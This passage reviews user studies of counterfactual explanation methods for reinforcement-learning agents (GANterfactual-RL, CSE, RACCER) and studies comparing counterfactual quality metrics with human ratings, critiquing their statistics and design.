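The GANterfactual-RL group scored significantly higher than the group without counterfactuals (p = 0.001) and the CSE group (p = 0.038). The group's average score was 55% of the maximum, although the paper gives 50%. Huber and colleagues cite similar studies in which people scored 37% with saliency maps and 60% with a method that splits the agent's expected reward into its sources.

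Huber and colleagues expected CSE to mislead people and do worse than no explanation because of its low validity. The CSE group instead scored higher than the group given no explanation, and the researchers concluded that even these counterfactuals helped. The study doesn't establish that, though it also offers no evidence that CSE did harm. The researchers tested only whether the CSE group scored lower, which gave p = 0.953, and a test for a difference in either direction would give p of roughly 0.1.

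If the frames in the study were typical, the agent would have taken the target action in only three or four of CSE's 15 frames and in about eight of GANterfactual-RL's. Invalid frames may still have been useful because participants only had to name an important object. If the ghosts keep changing from frame to frame, a viewer may correctly guess that ghosts affect the agent's choices, even when a given change would not alter its action.

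The way Huber and colleagues excluded participants may have exaggerated the benefit of counterfactuals. They recruited 30 people per group and removed those who never looked at a counterfactual, gave nonsensical answers or finished far too quickly. They removed seven people from the GANterfactual-RL group, two from the CSE group and none from the group without counterfactuals. People in that last group couldn't be removed for ignoring counterfactuals, so inattentive ones may have stayed in and lowered its average. The GANterfactual-RL group also had the most positive attitude to AI from the start.

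Gajcin and Dusparic tested understanding by asking people to predict the agent's actions. Olson and colleagues had avoided this measure because earlier research found that people given explanations sometimes did worse than random guessing in complex games. The measure is more practical in Stochastic GridWorld, where the rules are simple. For each of two agents, participants saw ten states with the agent's action, along with one counterfactual state for CHOP and one for SHOOT. They then predicted the agent's action in ten new states without explanations.

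The 63 people who saw RACCER's states predicted 76.2% of the actions correctly, compared with 70.9% for the 58 who saw GANterfactual-RL's (p = 0.0185). That is about one more correct prediction in every 20. Every participant saw counterfactuals, so the study didn't test whether either method was better than no explanation.

### Choosing an agent and liking the explanation

Better understanding did not help people choose between agents. Huber and colleagues asked participants which of two Ms Pacman agents should play for them, either to score more points or to survive longer. Neither method improved the choices, and GANterfactual-RL's group did slightly worse than the others, if anything. Huber and colleagues suggest that the choice also requires knowledge of the game. An aggressive agent can earn more points by eating blue ghosts, but people often assume that the agent that survives longer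 will score more.

That explanation is less convincing for RACCER's study, where the difference between the agents was simple. One agent walked around walls to avoid losing points, and the other chopped through them to finish sooner. Participants were asked which agent they would choose to lose fewer points and which to finish sooner. They were right 53% of the time with RACCER and 59% with GANterfactual-RL, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants may have done poorly because both agents shoot when the line of fire is clear, so they could predict many moves without noticing what the agents did at walls.

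People also did not necessarily like the explanations that helped them. In Huber and colleagues' study, satisfaction after the understanding task averaged 3.77 out of 5 without counterfactuals and 3.20 with CSE, a significant drop. The paper reports only that GANterfactual-RL did not increase satisfaction. But its test for an increase gave p = 0.996, so a test for a decrease would give about 0.004. This suggests that the GANterfactual-RL group, which had the best understanding, was less satisfied than the group without counterfactuals. Some participants complained about visual faults in the frames.

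Participants in the RACCER study rated its explanations significantly more useful, detailed and complete than GANterfactual-RL's, but not more trustworthy, reliable or actionable. The actionability result is surprising because RACCER looks for states that are easy to reach. However, Gajcin and Dusparic describe showing participants the counterfactual states, not the actions that lead to them, so participants may not have known how to reach those states.

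Asking people whether they are satisfied with an explanation is a poor way to test whether they understand the agent. In Olson and colleagues' study, all 60 participants said the explanations were useful, but fewer than half of those who saw real frames then identified the faulty agent.

### Why the studies cannot isolate a metric

Each study compares whole methods, so the explanations differ on several metrics at once.

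| Comparison | Which did better | What differed |
|---|---|---|
| CSE and nearest real frames | CSE | Realism, distance from the query, choice of target action, amount of highlighting |
| GANterfactual-RL and CSE | GANterfactual-RL | Validity, proximity, sparsity, visual faults |
| RACCER and GANterfactual-RL | RACCER | Validity, sparsity, path length, path fidelity, stochastic certainty |

GANterfactual-RL beat CSE on every metric that Huber and colleagues measured, so its better result with people could be due to any of them. In RACCER's study, Gajcin and Dusparic held realism constant by showing only realistic states. But RACCER's states are always valid, while only 58% of GANterfactual-RL's were valid for the trained agent in the same game. If a state is labelled SHOOT but the agent would not shoot in it, the participant learns something false about the agent. Such errors alone could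 account for a difference of five percentage points in prediction accuracy, even if reachability had no effect.

The effect of validity would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could split one generator's frames into valid and invalid sets and show each set to a different group, using the same labels. They would also have to match the size of the edits across the two sets, since valid edits may be larger.

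Reachability is harder to isolate because reachable and unreachable counterfactuals tend to differ from the original state in different features. On the grid, the agent can remove a wall but can never move the dragon, so a study that compared the two kinds of edit would also be comparing explanations about walls with explanations about the dragon. A study could avoid this by using only edits that remove a wall and varying how many actions the agent needs to produce the edited state.

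### Comparing metric scores with human ratings

Keane and colleagues argue that the usual distance metrics have no psychological grounding. They knew of no user study showing whether L1, L2 or some other distance best matches people's sense of how close two situations are. They also object that it is circular to score a method by the definition of plausibility that guided its design.

More recent studies of classifiers have compared metrics directly with human judgements. In *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, 167 people each rated 12 of 85 counterfactuals for accuracy, understandability, plausibility, detail and satisfaction. The counterfactuals explained predictions of mushroom edibility, obesity level and heart disease. The study correlated the average rating of each counterfactual with seven metrics, including sparsity, L1 distance and distance to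 the nearest real examples.

Across all 85, only the trust score correlated significantly with the overall rating. This metric compares the distance to examples of the predicted category with the distance to examples of the nearest other category. Its correlation was 0.307, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation in ratings. The other six correlations were all weaker than 0.1.

The results also differed between datasets. For mushrooms, sparsity, L1 distance and two other metrics had correlations of −0.38 to −0.64 with some of the ratings, which the paper interprets as a preference for fewer and smaller changes. For obesity levels, people seemed to prefer explanations that covered more of the important features. For heart disease, no metric correlated significantly with the ratings.

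The direction of these preferences is uncertain. The paper lists the answers from 1 for "definitely yes" to 4 for "definitely no" and doesn't mention reversing the scale. If the analysis used the numbers as listed, a lower rating is better and every preference is reversed. The strength of the correlations would be the same either way.

Combining metrics did not help much in predicting ratings. The study tried all 127 combinations of the seven metrics with five types of prediction model. On average, each type predicted the ratings of new counterfactuals less accurately than guessing the mean rating every time. One of the better results was for satisfaction with the heart disease explanations, where the best combination used three metrics and explained 33% of the variation. Adding more metrics made the predictions worse.

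The metrics may still be relevant despite these weak results. With 25 to 30 counterfactuals per dataset, the study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.5 or more. All the counterfactuals were valid and came from one method that already aims for closeness and plausibility, so none were very bad. A metric could separate very bad explanations from decent ones well but still fail to rank the decent ones. Average ratings also varied little, with a standard deviation of 0.22 on the four-point scale.

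A dataset with more varied explanations would be a better test. *Predicting Satisfaction of Counterfactual Explanations from Human Ratings of Explanatory Qualities* (2025) uses 206 people's ratings of 30 scenarios, some of which researchers had altered to widen the range of quality. It relates satisfaction to other human ratings, such as feasibility and trust, rather than to computed metrics. However, researchers could calculate the metrics for the same scenarios.

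The results for the metrics are somewhat better when people choose between two explanations. In *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations*, Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues (2025) showed 20 people 20 pairs of ways to turn a rejected loan application into a successful one. Participants preferred the closer option in about 64% of cases and the sparser one in about 69%, where guessing would give 50%. These percentages may be different for ordinary pairs, because the researchers picked only pairs in which the closer option became the more distant one once they weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change.

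The participants disagreed about which changes were difficult. One participant would rather have moved from a private to a government job than borrowed less. In a second study, with 41 people, Choudhury and colleagues gave each person their own weights and a limit on how far each feature could acceptably change. The resulting model predicted 84% of their choices. They also cite a 2024 study by Tominaga and colleagues, which found no correlation between people's willingness to accept such advice and its proximity or sparsity.

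These personal weights measure how much effort a change would take for the applicant. They could be useful when an agent's user has to carry out the change, such as an operator who has to free a stuck robot. A person watching Space Invaders makes no effort when an enemy disappears, so a distance that counts changed objects may suit that viewer better. Experiments by Warren and colleagues (2023) with more than 330 people, mentioned by Choudhury and colleagues, offer some indirect support. Participants found counterfactuals that changed only categories easier to interpret than those that changed both categories and numbers. An edit that removes a whole enemy may therefore be easier to understand than one that also shifts several objects by a few pixels, but the experiments did not involve agents.
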